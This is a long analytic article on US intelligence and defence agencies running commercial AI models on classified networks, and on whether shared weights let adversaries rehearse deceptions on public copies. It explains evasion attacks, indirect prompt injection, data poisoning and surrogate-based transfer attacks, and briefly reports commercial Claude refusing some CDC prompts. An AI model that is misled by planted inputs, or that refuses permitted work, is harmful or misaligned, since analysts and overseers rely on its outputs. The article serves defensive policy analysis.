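# Intelligence agencies' use of commercial AI models as a shared attack surface

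## What a shared attack surface is, and what an air gap blocks

Intelligence agencies and armed forces use commercial AI models to translate, sort and summarise the material they collect. Many of these models run on classified networks, which are closed systems for secret information, but the companies that supply them also sell the same or closely related models to the public. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon runs commercial models on classified systems and in unclassified office tools, and that military users of Maven, a Palantir data platform, have used OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

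A system's attack surface is all the points at which an adversary can influence it. For an AI model, this includes the material it processes. Two models share an attack surface when an input that misleads one also misleads the other. If an agency's model shared an attack surface with a public model, a foreign intelligence service could rent or download the public model, test false or altered material on it, and release only what worked. If many agencies depended on the same model, or on models similar enough to fail on the same inputs, the result would be a model monoculture.

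### From training to a classified cloud

A foundation model, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that others then adapt to many tasks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how a typical language model is trained. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the open internet, and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The developer then trains it on a far smaller set of sample answers written by people. After that, human judges compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns from those comparisons to score outputs, and the language model learns to produce outputs that score well. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the very large set of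 numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Both developers and customers can fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset.

A developer can publish a model's weights, so anyone can download and change them, or keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model. Other organisations then build on the model by adding instructions, connecting it to their documents or fine-tuning it. Because a few foundation models support many products, Vassilev and colleagues warn that one model's vulnerabilities can affect a wide range of applications and users.

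A model's weights are files, so a vendor can copy them into a data centre with no link to the internet. The copy that runs there is an air-gapped deployment. Microsoft put a GPT-4 model into a top-secret cloud in 2024. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reported that the model was static, meaning it could read files but did not learn from them. Its users could not train it on new data either, according to Defense One's *ChatGPT, plan my top-secret mission*. Such a copy keeps the same weights until somebody brings in new ones.

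The Pentagon assigns each cloud an Impact Level (IL) based on the sensitivity of the data it may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency's (DISA's) *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) defines four levels. IL2 covers unclassified information that needs no special control, and IL4 covers controlled unclassified information. IL5 adds controlled information that needs more protection, including unclassified national security systems, and IL6 covers information classified up to Secret. The guide does not apply above Secret. DISA's *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History* records that the agency removed an earlier section on clouds beyond Level 6 "to alleviate confusion". The "IL7" in recent Pentagon announcements is therefore only a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their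 AI* (2026).

An IL6 cloud must be in a facility approved for classified work, physically separate from customers outside the federal government, and may connect only to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret network. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes these rules and states that cleared US citizens operate Microsoft's IL6 cloud, which follows the same principles and architecture as its commercial cloud. The rules cover buildings, network connections and staff, but they don't change a model's weights. A passage that confuses a model in a commercial data centre should therefore also confuse an identical copy at IL6, if both copies receive the same instructions with it.

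### A document and an image on the way to an analyst

The general shape of intelligence pipelines is public, though the details are secret. Anthropic has described its model, Claude, as one part of Palantir workflows that process large amounts of complex data on classified networks. A simplified pipeline is enough to show where an adversary can get in.

Suppose an agency intercepts an email in which a foreign logistics officer writes that a load of rocket fuel will not leave its depot before the 14th. Software extracts the text and somebody moves it to the classified network, where a translation model puts it into English. A language model combines it with other messages about the depot and writes a three-line summary. The analyst reads the summary, may open the translation, and less often checks the original. If the translation dropped the "not", the mistake carries through every later stage,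 and the summary reads as smoothly as a correct one.

When a satellite photographs an airfield, software corrects the image for angle and light. A detection model then draws boxes around what it classes as aircraft or missile launchers and gives each box a confidence score. A language model turns the counts into a sentence such as "There are eight launchers, up from three last week." If the analyst looks only at images that the software has flagged, a launcher that the detector missed may never be seen by a person.

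The adversary can influence either result without touching the agency's network. The officer may have written the email for someone to intercept, and some of the launchers may be canvas and plywood decoys. Such deception is much older than computers, but models add a stage that makes different mistakes from a person's and that a deceiver may be able to test beforehand. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters an input so that it looks much the same to a person but changes the model's output. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that a vision system classified as speed-limit signs.

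Attackers can also exploit the text a model reads. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it must process through the same channel, so a sentence inside a document can act as an instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection.

Attackers don't always use sophisticated methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing webpages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign of the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

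### The network path and the content path

These examples all use the content path, meaning the material an agency collects. The network path is the agency's computer connections, which an adversary can use to break in, steal weights or prompts, send its own queries to the deployed model, or extract secrets.

An air gap defends against the second kind of access, which needs a connection. The official definition from CISA (2020), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, is that two systems have no physical connection and data passes between them only manually, under human control. Writers on AI deployments often use the term more loosely, for any network not connected to the internet. Some classified networks also exchange data through cross-domain solutions, which are filtered gateways between networks of different classification, and DISA lists a security control for clouds that use one. All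 of these arrangements let material into the network.

An air gap still provides substantial protection. Manson reported that spy agencies worried a language model would leak their data or give hackers a way in. Isolation makes both much harder. It also prevents outsiders from querying the deployed copy to test attacks. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques can evade a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries if the attacker can submit samples and see the resulting labels. On a closed network, an injected instruction to send files to an outside address would also fail, though injected text might still distort a summary.

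But no agency can close the content path without giving up its work. Its job is to examine material such as foreign emails, broadcasts and pictures of airfields, and adversaries can write, stage or alter any of it. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four capabilities that someone attacking a generative system may have: control of training data, query access, control of the resources that the model ingests while running, and control of the model itself. An air gap removes query access and makes it very hard to tamper with the deployed weights, but it does little to protect the ingested resources. It also comes too late to stop data poisoning, because pre-training happens before anyone carries the weights inside. In data poisoning, an attacker places material in training data so that models trained on it behave as the attacker wants.

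### Four degrees of overlap

An adversary without access to the deployed copy has to practise on another model, and the value of that practice depends on how much the two models share. Vendors have a commercial reason to keep them similar. Defense One reported that Microsoft wanted users of classified systems to have the same tools as the corporate world. The Pentagon promised "a familiar commercial experience" when it added ChatGPT Mil to its unclassified IL5 portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

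Two deployments of a model overlap most when they run the same weights. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, by then on a classified network, was running o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI also sold to the public. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), which the laboratory serves, confirmed that Venado was running OpenAI's "o-series" models. OpenAI had earlier promised "o1 or another o-series model" in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. The shared product name makes it plausible that the weights are identical, but doesn't prove it. Venado also serves nuclear weapons laboratories, not intelligence analysts.

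Openly published weights would remove most of the doubt. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in May 2026 that the suppliers for classified networks included open-source ones, Breaking Defense reported. If an agency ran such a model unchanged, an adversary could download the same file and study every weight in it.

A model tuned for government use shares less of its attack surface with the public version. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced a custom set of models available only to customers in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that the company had adapted them for classified material, intelligence and defence documents, languages and dialects, and cybersecurity data. Reading a foreign email would draw on several of those skills, so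 the public Claude might be a poor guide to how Claude Gov would handle one. Or the adaptation might have left old weaknesses in place. "Custom" can mean anything from light fine-tuning to extensive separate training.

An agency and an adversary may also have different versions of one vendor's model. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September 2026 that Maven users liked the "newer versions" of ChatGPT, but Michael did not specify which ones. An adversary with an ordinary subscription may have an older or newer version. Air gaps tend to widen this difference, since the vendor can update its public service at any time, while a static copy stays the same until someone brings in new files.

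In the weakest form of sharing, two models have only components and training data in common. A foreign service might have spent 2025 studying Claude because Maven ran on it. By September 2026, Michael said, the Maven work had moved to other vendors' models "months ago", after a dispute over contract terms. The service's findings would now be useful only if they applied to those models, which share little with Claude beyond their general design and a large amount of scraped web text. The findings might be worthless, but they could hold up surprisingly well if the weaknesses come from what the models share.

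Two agencies can use the same vendor without having the same attack surface. Anthropic's *Claude for government* offers ordinary programming access with authorisations up to IL6 and, separately, Claude Gov for classified environments, so two agencies that both use Claude may not be using the same model.

### What practice on a public model leaves out

Even an adversary with identical weights holds only one part of the system. It doesn't have the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before each input. A model told to report only what two sources confirm will handle a planted letter differently from one told to list every claim. The adversary also lacks the sources used in retrieval-augmented generation, where software looks up related documents and adds them to the model's input. One of those documents may be a secret report that contradicts the letter. A translation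 model may also simplify the wording that the deception relied on. Finally, the person who reads the output may know the depot well and can ask for another satellite pass.

Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the target, black-box if it has almost none, and gray-box in between. An adversary with the right weights has close to white-box knowledge of the model and gray-box knowledge of the system around it. But it can't see the model's summary of its letter, so it has to guess the result from what the other government does, weeks later if at all.

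Some of these gaps are narrower than they look. An adversary can test material under many plausible prompts and keep what misleads the model under most of them. The analyst is a safeguard only for the sources she opens, and agencies want these tools because they have more material than people can read. The Pentagon's use of several vendors may help more, since an outsider now has to guess which model will process a given item. Vincent reported that Michael called reliance on a single model a mistake, but the reason Michael gave was that the model might fall behind its competitors.

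A surrogate model is one that an adversary can query or download and uses in place of a model it cannot reach. A transfer attack is an input prepared against a surrogate and then used against the inaccessible model. In some of the research that Vassilev and colleagues survey, the attacker builds the surrogate by querying the target and training on its responses, which an air gap prevents. Other researchers trained groups of surrogates without querying the target, which an air gap does not prevent. In one civilian case, researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection by training a "shadow" model and using what they learned from it against the real system. An adversary interested in commercial foundation models may not have to train a surrogate, because the vendor sells access to one. Whether the attack then works on the target depends partly on the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's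 complexity.

Let S be the event that the surrogate misreads an item, and D the event that the deployed system misreads it. The danger depends on how far P(D | S), the chance that the deployed system misreads an item that the surrogate misread, exceeds P(D), its ordinary failure rate on items of that kind. A count of successes on the surrogate would not measure this, because some items are hard for every model. If the two probabilities are equal, the adversary has learned nothing from its practice. If P(D | S) is close to 1 and P(D) is small, a subscription to the public model is nearly as useful to the adversary as a terminal inside the agency. Outsiders cannot measure either probability on a classified system, so they have to estimate both from public records and experiments on other models.

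## The public record on language models in US classified networks

Public knowledge of these deployments comes from company announcements, interviews with officials and, since 2026, a lawsuit. These sources identify most of the vendors and give approximate dates. They seldom give a model's version, so outsiders usually have to infer how much the deployments overlap from vendors' product descriptions.

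### OpenAI's models in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud

In May 2024, Microsoft announced GPT-4 for its top-secret cloud. Defense One reported that the company had worked on the project for about 18 months and that defence officials still had to approve the tool before agencies could use it on classified systems. An authorisation followed on 16 January 2025. In *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025), Douglas Phillips, a Microsoft president, announced that 26 more products in the Azure Government Top Secret cloud, including the service that provides OpenAI's models, could operate under Intelligence Community Directive 503. The directive sets out how intelligence agencies accept the security risk of a computer system.

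Phillips named GPT-4o as an available model and promised agencies the same AI capabilities that commercial customers had. This is about as close as a vendor has come to describing the highest degree of overlap, though he did not say that the weights were identical. GPT-4o was authorised for classified use about eight months after OpenAI released it to the public in May 2024.

Phillips wrote that customers could connect the models to their own data or fine-tune them on it, which users of the 2024 version could not do. They could also run open-source models in the same cloud or build their own. An agency that did none of this would be running something very close to the public GPT-4o, while another agency counted as a user of the same service might have changed its copy a great deal.

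Prompts and outputs stay inside the Top Secret cloud, and OpenAI does not receive them. This protects secrets, but if a planted document misleads the classified copy of the model, OpenAI will not find out unless someone at the agency notices the error and reports it.

### Claude and Claude Gov

The record on Anthropic is fuller because the company sued the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed facts that US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that the Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Palantir brought Claude into the Pentagon's classified work, and Amazon's cloud was another route to government customers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain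 Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an April 2026 order in which a federal appeals court in Washington wrote that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 in connection with various military operations.

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, about three months after the Pentagon started using it, but Microsoft announced GPT-4 eight months before the January authorisation. Press release dates therefore do not reliably show when a model began processing classified material.

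The California court also described how Claude Gov differs from the commercial product. For commercial Claude, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Only some of these protections carry over to Claude Gov. Its monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't change what the model does. The usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

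Most of these differences would matter little to someone forging a logistics email. A safeguard that screens for harmful requests would probably not flag a message about rocket fuel, and a usage policy is only a contract. It would matter more to the forger whether the two models translate and summarise differently, which was not at issue in the case.

One incident does show the versions behaving differently. In 2025 the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the court attributed the refusals to the use of the general model instead of a specially tailored Claude Gov. An adversary who practised on the public model might therefore get a refusal where an analyst would get an answer. But this is a difference in which tasks the models will accept, and a model that won't discuss a pathogen may still interpret a false shipping record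 exactly as Claude Gov would.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models for its whole workforce, in December 2025. Google's Gemini for Government came first, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The contract dispute kept Claude off the portal. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government were added on 31 August 2026. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described them as special versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

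GenAI.mil is a large deployment, but the public record places it on unclassified networks. Vincent reported that all three models had cleared IL5. However, in a January 2026 strategy memorandum, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, described the portal as a way to give staff leading models "at all classification levels" (Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, 2026). The portal still matters to a deceiver because unclassified work includes foreign news and other material that an adversary can write, but it is weaker evidence about what happens to intercepted messages.

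### The Pentagon's reliance on Claude

Emil Michael told reporters in September 2026 that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", Vincent reported. This can't be literally true, because Gemini had been on GenAI.mil since December 2025 and OpenAI's models had been authorised for a top-secret cloud since January 2025. The remark fits the Pentagon's classified work better. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reported that of the original GenAI.mil partners, only Anthropic then had models in the department's classified workflows.

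For part of 2025 and early 2026, one family of models probably handled most of the Pentagon's classified language work, even though a rival had permission to operate. This is the closest thing on record to an official admission of a model monoculture. An adversary could have made a good guess at which model would process its material.

The Pentagon's attempt to remove Claude shows how heavily it relied on the model. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products. That deadline passed in late August. On 10 September, Michael said the migration was about 90% complete and that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago".

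Several people gave a different account in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report from early October. They said that the department had used Claude as recently as the week before, for intelligence analysis and in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. Michael spoke on the record and was in a position to know, but he had a reason to present the migration as smooth. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, but there were several, including contractors who work closely with the Pentagon. Both accounts could be partly true if Palantir had connected other models to Maven while some users kept using Claude.

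On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* also reported the confirmation. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools were not "plug and play". For just over seven months, anyone who followed the news knew that the Pentagon was still trying to stop using Claude. The dispute revealed which model the Pentagon used, which a foreign intelligence service would ordinarily have to work hard to learn, while the public version of Claude remained on sale.

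The courts have not fully settled the matter. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding the government's broad measures illegal. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. This second designation rests on a law with a broader definition of supply chain risk, which requires no hostile intent (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C.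 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems. A reversal would make it easier for Claude to return, so an adversary's work on Claude may still be useful.

### Eight companies and the search for replacements

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, all eight will provide resources to deploy their products on IL6 and IL7 networks. The release gives no model names, versions or start dates. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight were already authorised to operate on classified networks, and Pentagon spokespeople did not answer its questions.

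The eight companies may supply fewer than eight distinct models. Michael divided the suppliers into open-source providers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. An infrastructure company may host another company's model, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's. If Microsoft and OpenAI both supply ChatGPT models, an analyst who switches between them gains no variety. Michael did not say which suppliers were open-source, so an outsider can't tell whether any of the deployed weights are public.

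By September the replacements were in use. Michael said Maven users had found Grok much faster than ChatGPT and Claude, and that each model had its own strengths depending on the mission. The BBC's sources reported that OpenAI's tools had spread in some military departments. Measurements of model similarity are needed to determine whether the models also fail on different inputs.

### The NSA, the CIA and other agencies

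The public record is less detailed for individual intelligence agencies. The California court's finding about Claude refers to "intelligence and defense agencies" without naming any, and Microsoft offered its top-secret service to agencies across the defence and intelligence communities without identifying a customer. Neither source links the CIA to a particular model.

Slightly more is public about the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* relayed a Politico report, based on three people familiar with the effort, that General Joshua Rudd had set up a task force in May 2026. Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. The task force will assess how the two organisations can safely run models from OpenAI, Google and others on "high-side" systems, the most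 highly classified networks. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, and the NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the technical expertise.

This seems inconsistent with Microsoft's announcement that OpenAI's models had been available for top-secret work since January 2025. The most likely explanation is that there are many top-secret networks and permission on one doesn't extend to the others. The task force also had a specific motive, which Politico's sources linked to new models that find software vulnerabilities faster than the best human hackers. A model that the NSA brings in to examine code might never process a foreign email, although other uses would be easy to add once it is on the network.

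Outside the intelligence agencies, the Los Alamos deployment of OpenAI's o-series models is still one of the few cases in the public record where both the model family and the classified machine are named.

### Rules that pull deployed and public models together

The most direct pressure towards overlap comes from Hegseth's January memorandum. He wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old". He ordered its Chief Digital and AI Office to set up a delivery schedule with vendors so that the latest models could be deployed within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future models.

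The target is for the Pentagon to receive its copy within 30 days of a model's public release. A vendor that spent four months retraining each release for military use would miss that target, so the rule favours versions that differ little from the public one, or vendors that prepare the government version before launch. A foreign intelligence service can begin testing the public model on the day of release, before the Pentagon's copy is due, and knows from the target roughly when its results will become useful.

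Fast updates can also hurt an adversary, because a weakness may disappear within months of being found. A frozen copy keeps its weaknesses for as long as the agency uses it, so an adversary who found them early can keep exploiting them. However, vendors retire old models, so an adversary who starts late may find no public version of a frozen proprietary model to practise on. The 30-day rule reduces the risk from long-lived weaknesses in old models, but it also makes the agencies' models a closer match for those currently on sale.

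It's hard to tell how well the Pentagon follows the rule. GPT-4o's eight-month delay predates it. ChatGPT did not reach GenAI.mil until the end of August, but a delay in adding a vendor doesn't show a lag between versions, since OpenAI could have installed its newest model on the first day. Hegseth also set the target for the whole department and did not explain how it would work on an air-gapped network.

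President Trump extended the same aim to the intelligence agencies on 5 June 2026, when he signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described it as an attempt to speed up the use of advanced AI while protecting the systems from foreign theft and manipulation. The memorandum applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence community and any other agency with a national security role. These agencies had 120 days to revise their procurement to quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors, "closing the capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce.

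An agency could in principle match the capability of the public's tools with a model that nobody outside it has seen, so similar capability does not imply shared weights. But under the memorandum, agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source technology by default, and may use customised or internally developed systems where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.

Two other provisions affect how much agencies share with each other. Where possible, agencies must make customised systems available across the whole national security enterprise. Within 120 days, several agency heads also had to start joint exchanges of data and models, accessible across multiple enclaves (separately secured networks). If one agency fine-tunes a model to translate military Russian, the model has less in common with anything an adversary can rent, so practising on a public model helps the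 adversary less. But if five other agencies adopt it through such an exchange, a deception that gets through can mislead all six in the same way, and an analyst who checks one agency's translation against another's will find that they agree.

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. An earlier deadline, on 3 September, covered a governance policy for AI in national security systems, a classified annex and a plan for more computing power. There appears to be no public confirmation that the agencies finished the procurement changes or opened the exchanges on time. This is only weak evidence that they missed the deadline, since Trump did not order them to make either one public, and the exchanges would run partly on classified networks.

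### What separates the government's copies

The published descriptions of "ChatGPT Mil" are mostly about the product around the model, so it is unclear whether the model differs from ChatGPT's, as the name suggests. The Pentagon promised a version tailored to military needs and built around chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, all of which the public service also offers. Further features would be "sequenced over time". The tailoring might be new training, which would change the model's weights, or it might be a system prompt and a secure login, which would not.

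Search is a more concrete difference. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, a commentary critical of the programme, says ChatGPT Mil has an "Offline Search capability" that gives detailed citations and can be refreshed with new information. If this means the model searches a stored collection instead of the live web, it will retrieve different supporting material from the public ChatGPT. A false news story backed by a dozen new websites might convince the public version but have no support in the stored collection. The story might also go unchallenged there if the collection lacks the page that debunks it.

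One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil also had no API, the interface through which software can call a model directly, and no access to an inbox. The same official complained of being unable to build agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Yet the Pentagon had claimed in May that GenAI.mil users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Perhaps access varies between offices, or the Pentagon counts simple saved workflows that the official would not call agents. The lack of inbox access reduces the attack surface, because the model cannot read a hostile email until somebody pastes it in.

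Updates are another source of difference. The California case showed that Anthropic has no access to its models once an agency has deployed them in a national security system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, and that the appeals court relied instead on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. NSPM-11 makes government control of updates a general policy by requiring that no company be able to materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The time needed for approval makes the 30-day target harder to meet.

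In the same ruling, the judges made an inference much like the one a foreign service would have to make. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This was apparently the CDC incident, which involved the commercial Claude. The judges accepted it as a reason to worry about Claude in military operations, where the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov. They may have been right to, but the commercial model's refusals are weak evidence about a version built to refuse less.

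The Pentagon reportedly plans to have companies train versions of their models on classified data. This could widen the gap between the models agencies use and the commercial models available to adversaries. An adversary couldn't obtain or copy such a version, and the classified data might include facts that help the model detect a deception, such as how a particular depot normally words its messages. But the version would still start from a commercial model's weights and might keep that model's weaknesses. It is not publicly known whether the plan has gone ahead.

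Sometimes the government has a model that the public can't get. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos at its release in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees kept using Anthropic's tools, including Mythos models, throughout the dispute. If that is right, a foreign service that could not get Mythos would have had to practise its attacks on a weaker Claude. This reverses the gap that NSPM-11 was meant to close, but it protects the agency only until the vendor releases something similar to everyone.

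The table sets out the main deployments. An entry of "unknown" means that the public descriptions don't support even a reasonable guess.

| Model | Network | Date | Overlap with the public model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Azure Government Top Secret | Announced May 2024 | Probably the same or nearly the same weights; version unknown | Defense One |
| GPT-4o | Azure Government Top Secret | Authorised January 2025 | Probably the same weights, unless an agency fine-tuned its copy | Microsoft |
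| Claude, versions unknown | Intelligence and defence agencies; networks unspecified | From 2024 | Unknown | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| Claude Gov | Pentagon, through partner platforms | March 2025 to about October 2026 | Tuned copy; extent of tuning unknown | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| OpenAI o-series | Venado supercomputer, classified | 2025 | Possibly the same weights | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
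| Gemini for Government | GenAI.mil, IL5 (unclassified) | December 2025 | Same vendor; version and tuning unknown | Vincent |
| ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government | GenAI.mil, IL5 (unclassified) | 31 August 2026 | Tailored; unclear whether the weights differ | Vincent |
| ChatGPT and Grok | Maven | In use by September 2026 | Same vendors; versions and tuning unknown | Vincent |
| Products of eight companies | IL6 and IL7 | Agreements announced May 2026 | Unknown; models not named | Department of War |
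| Models from OpenAI, Google and others | NSA and Cyber Command "high-side" systems | Under assessment from May 2026 | Unknown | The Decoder |

The strongest evidence of identical weights comes from the older entries, which date from when vendors still announced particular models. Since then, the Pentagon has announced brands and companies instead. "ChatGPT" covers many models that OpenAI has sold over several years, and an attack prepared on one may fail on the next. An adversary could narrow the list of possible models by assuming that the Pentagon follows its own 30-day rule, but would still have to guess which one was in use.

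### Volume of use and analytic tasks

The only substantial usage figures are for GenAI.mil. The Pentagon counted more than 1.3 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" in the first five months. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports almost 1.7 million users by the start of July. Even 90 million prompts from 1.3 million users would average only about 70 per user over five months, or 14 a month. Many people may have tried the portal once or twice while a minority used it every day. The figures predate ChatGPT Mil and Grok, so they cover use of Gemini.

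There are no comparable public figures for classified networks. Michael's 90% measures progress, and he did not say whether he was counting systems, contracts or users. One remaining system could matter more than all the others if it handled most of the intercepted text.

Public examples of tasks are scattered, and most have little to do with foreign intelligence. At a conference in November 2026, the officer who leads the Pentagon's GenAI task force described an agent that cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Another agent helped a team protecting the football World Cup cut the time needed for an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reported that his group builds its tools on GenAI.mil, Maven and another data platform, but did not identify the model behind either agent. Finishing a report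 in 90 seconds leaves less time for anyone to read the original material, though the saving may have come from typing and formatting.

Some plans come closer to intelligence analysis. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the Pentagon wants AI tools that track space and missile threats using several kinds of data, including classified intelligence reports. The models for this work are not public. Such a tool would combine reports that people or other models had already summarised, so a deception accepted early on could reach it as a trusted classified document.

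The BBC's anonymous sources gave the clearest account of analysis already under way. They said analysts used Maven to gather and organise satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential military targets. One source who had seen Palantir demonstrate the system said officials often used it to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors. These accounts don't show how often a person checked the model's work against the images. Kahn told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon would need to train users against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the machine. She also expected people with several models to compare their answers and learn that the systems work differently. An analyst who compared models' answers about a suspicious document would have a real chance of catching a deception designed for one model,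 provided the others did not misread it in the same way.

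## The public record on imagery analysis and machine translation

The detection models and translation engines in an intelligence pipeline are often separate from the language model that summarises their output. An adversary who knows that Maven runs ChatGPT and Grok therefore knows little about how Maven finds a missile launcher. Most of these specialised tools also resemble publicly sold products less than chatbots do, although recent contracts are narrowing the difference.

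### What Maven's models do

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses imagery and maps, work it calls geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), for the US armed forces and other intelligence agencies. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military work. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency took over the project's imagery work in January 2023. Breaking Defense (2024) dates the handover to 2022, which may be when the Pentagon decided on it.

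"Maven" now refers to two things. NGA Maven is a programme that produces computer vision models, which, according to Breaking Defense, detect, track and classify objects and detect patterns. Maven Smart System is Palantir's platform, where military users work with those detections and other data. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025) reported that NGA had paid Palantir $28 million to give more NGA analysts access to the platform. Emil Michael told Vincent about a switch from Claude to other vendors. This concerned language models in the Palantir system, and Michael did not suggest that the computer vision models had changed too.

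A second NGA programme, ASPEN, automates much of the work between receiving an image and issuing a report. ASPEN's tools include computer vision and automated intelligence reporting, which NGA plans to deliver on Secret and Top Secret networks (NGA, 2025). If a detector miscounted launchers, the error could reach a draft report before anyone had looked at the image.

NGA feeds Maven's detections into several other platforms. It also aims to supply vision models to the armed services for use on autonomous systems. A decoy that fooled one widely shared detector might mislead an analyst, a commander and a drone at the same time. Relying on one detector in this way would create a monoculture inside the government, even if no public model had the same weakness. An adversary would struggle to find the weakness in advance, but it might learn from a war which of its decoys drew fire.

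### Who builds and labels the models

A detector learns from examples that people have labelled. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told reporters that a person identifies an object and marks it in a way the model can use (Defense One, 2024). In an image of an airfield, this could mean drawing a box around every aircraft and entering its type. NGA is also trying to create labels from its analysts' structured records of what they have seen.

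In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) sought a contractor for Sequoia, a seven-year data labelling contract worth up to $708 million. Defense Daily's *NGA Releases RFP For $708 Million Data Labeling Effort* reported that one company would win the whole contract. A single contractor can apply the same definition of a launcher everywhere, but its mistakes could also reach many models. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) warn in *Mind the Gap* that people who create or curate training data can introduce weaknesses on purpose or by accident. They discuss commercial foundation models, but the same risk applies to labels made for the government.

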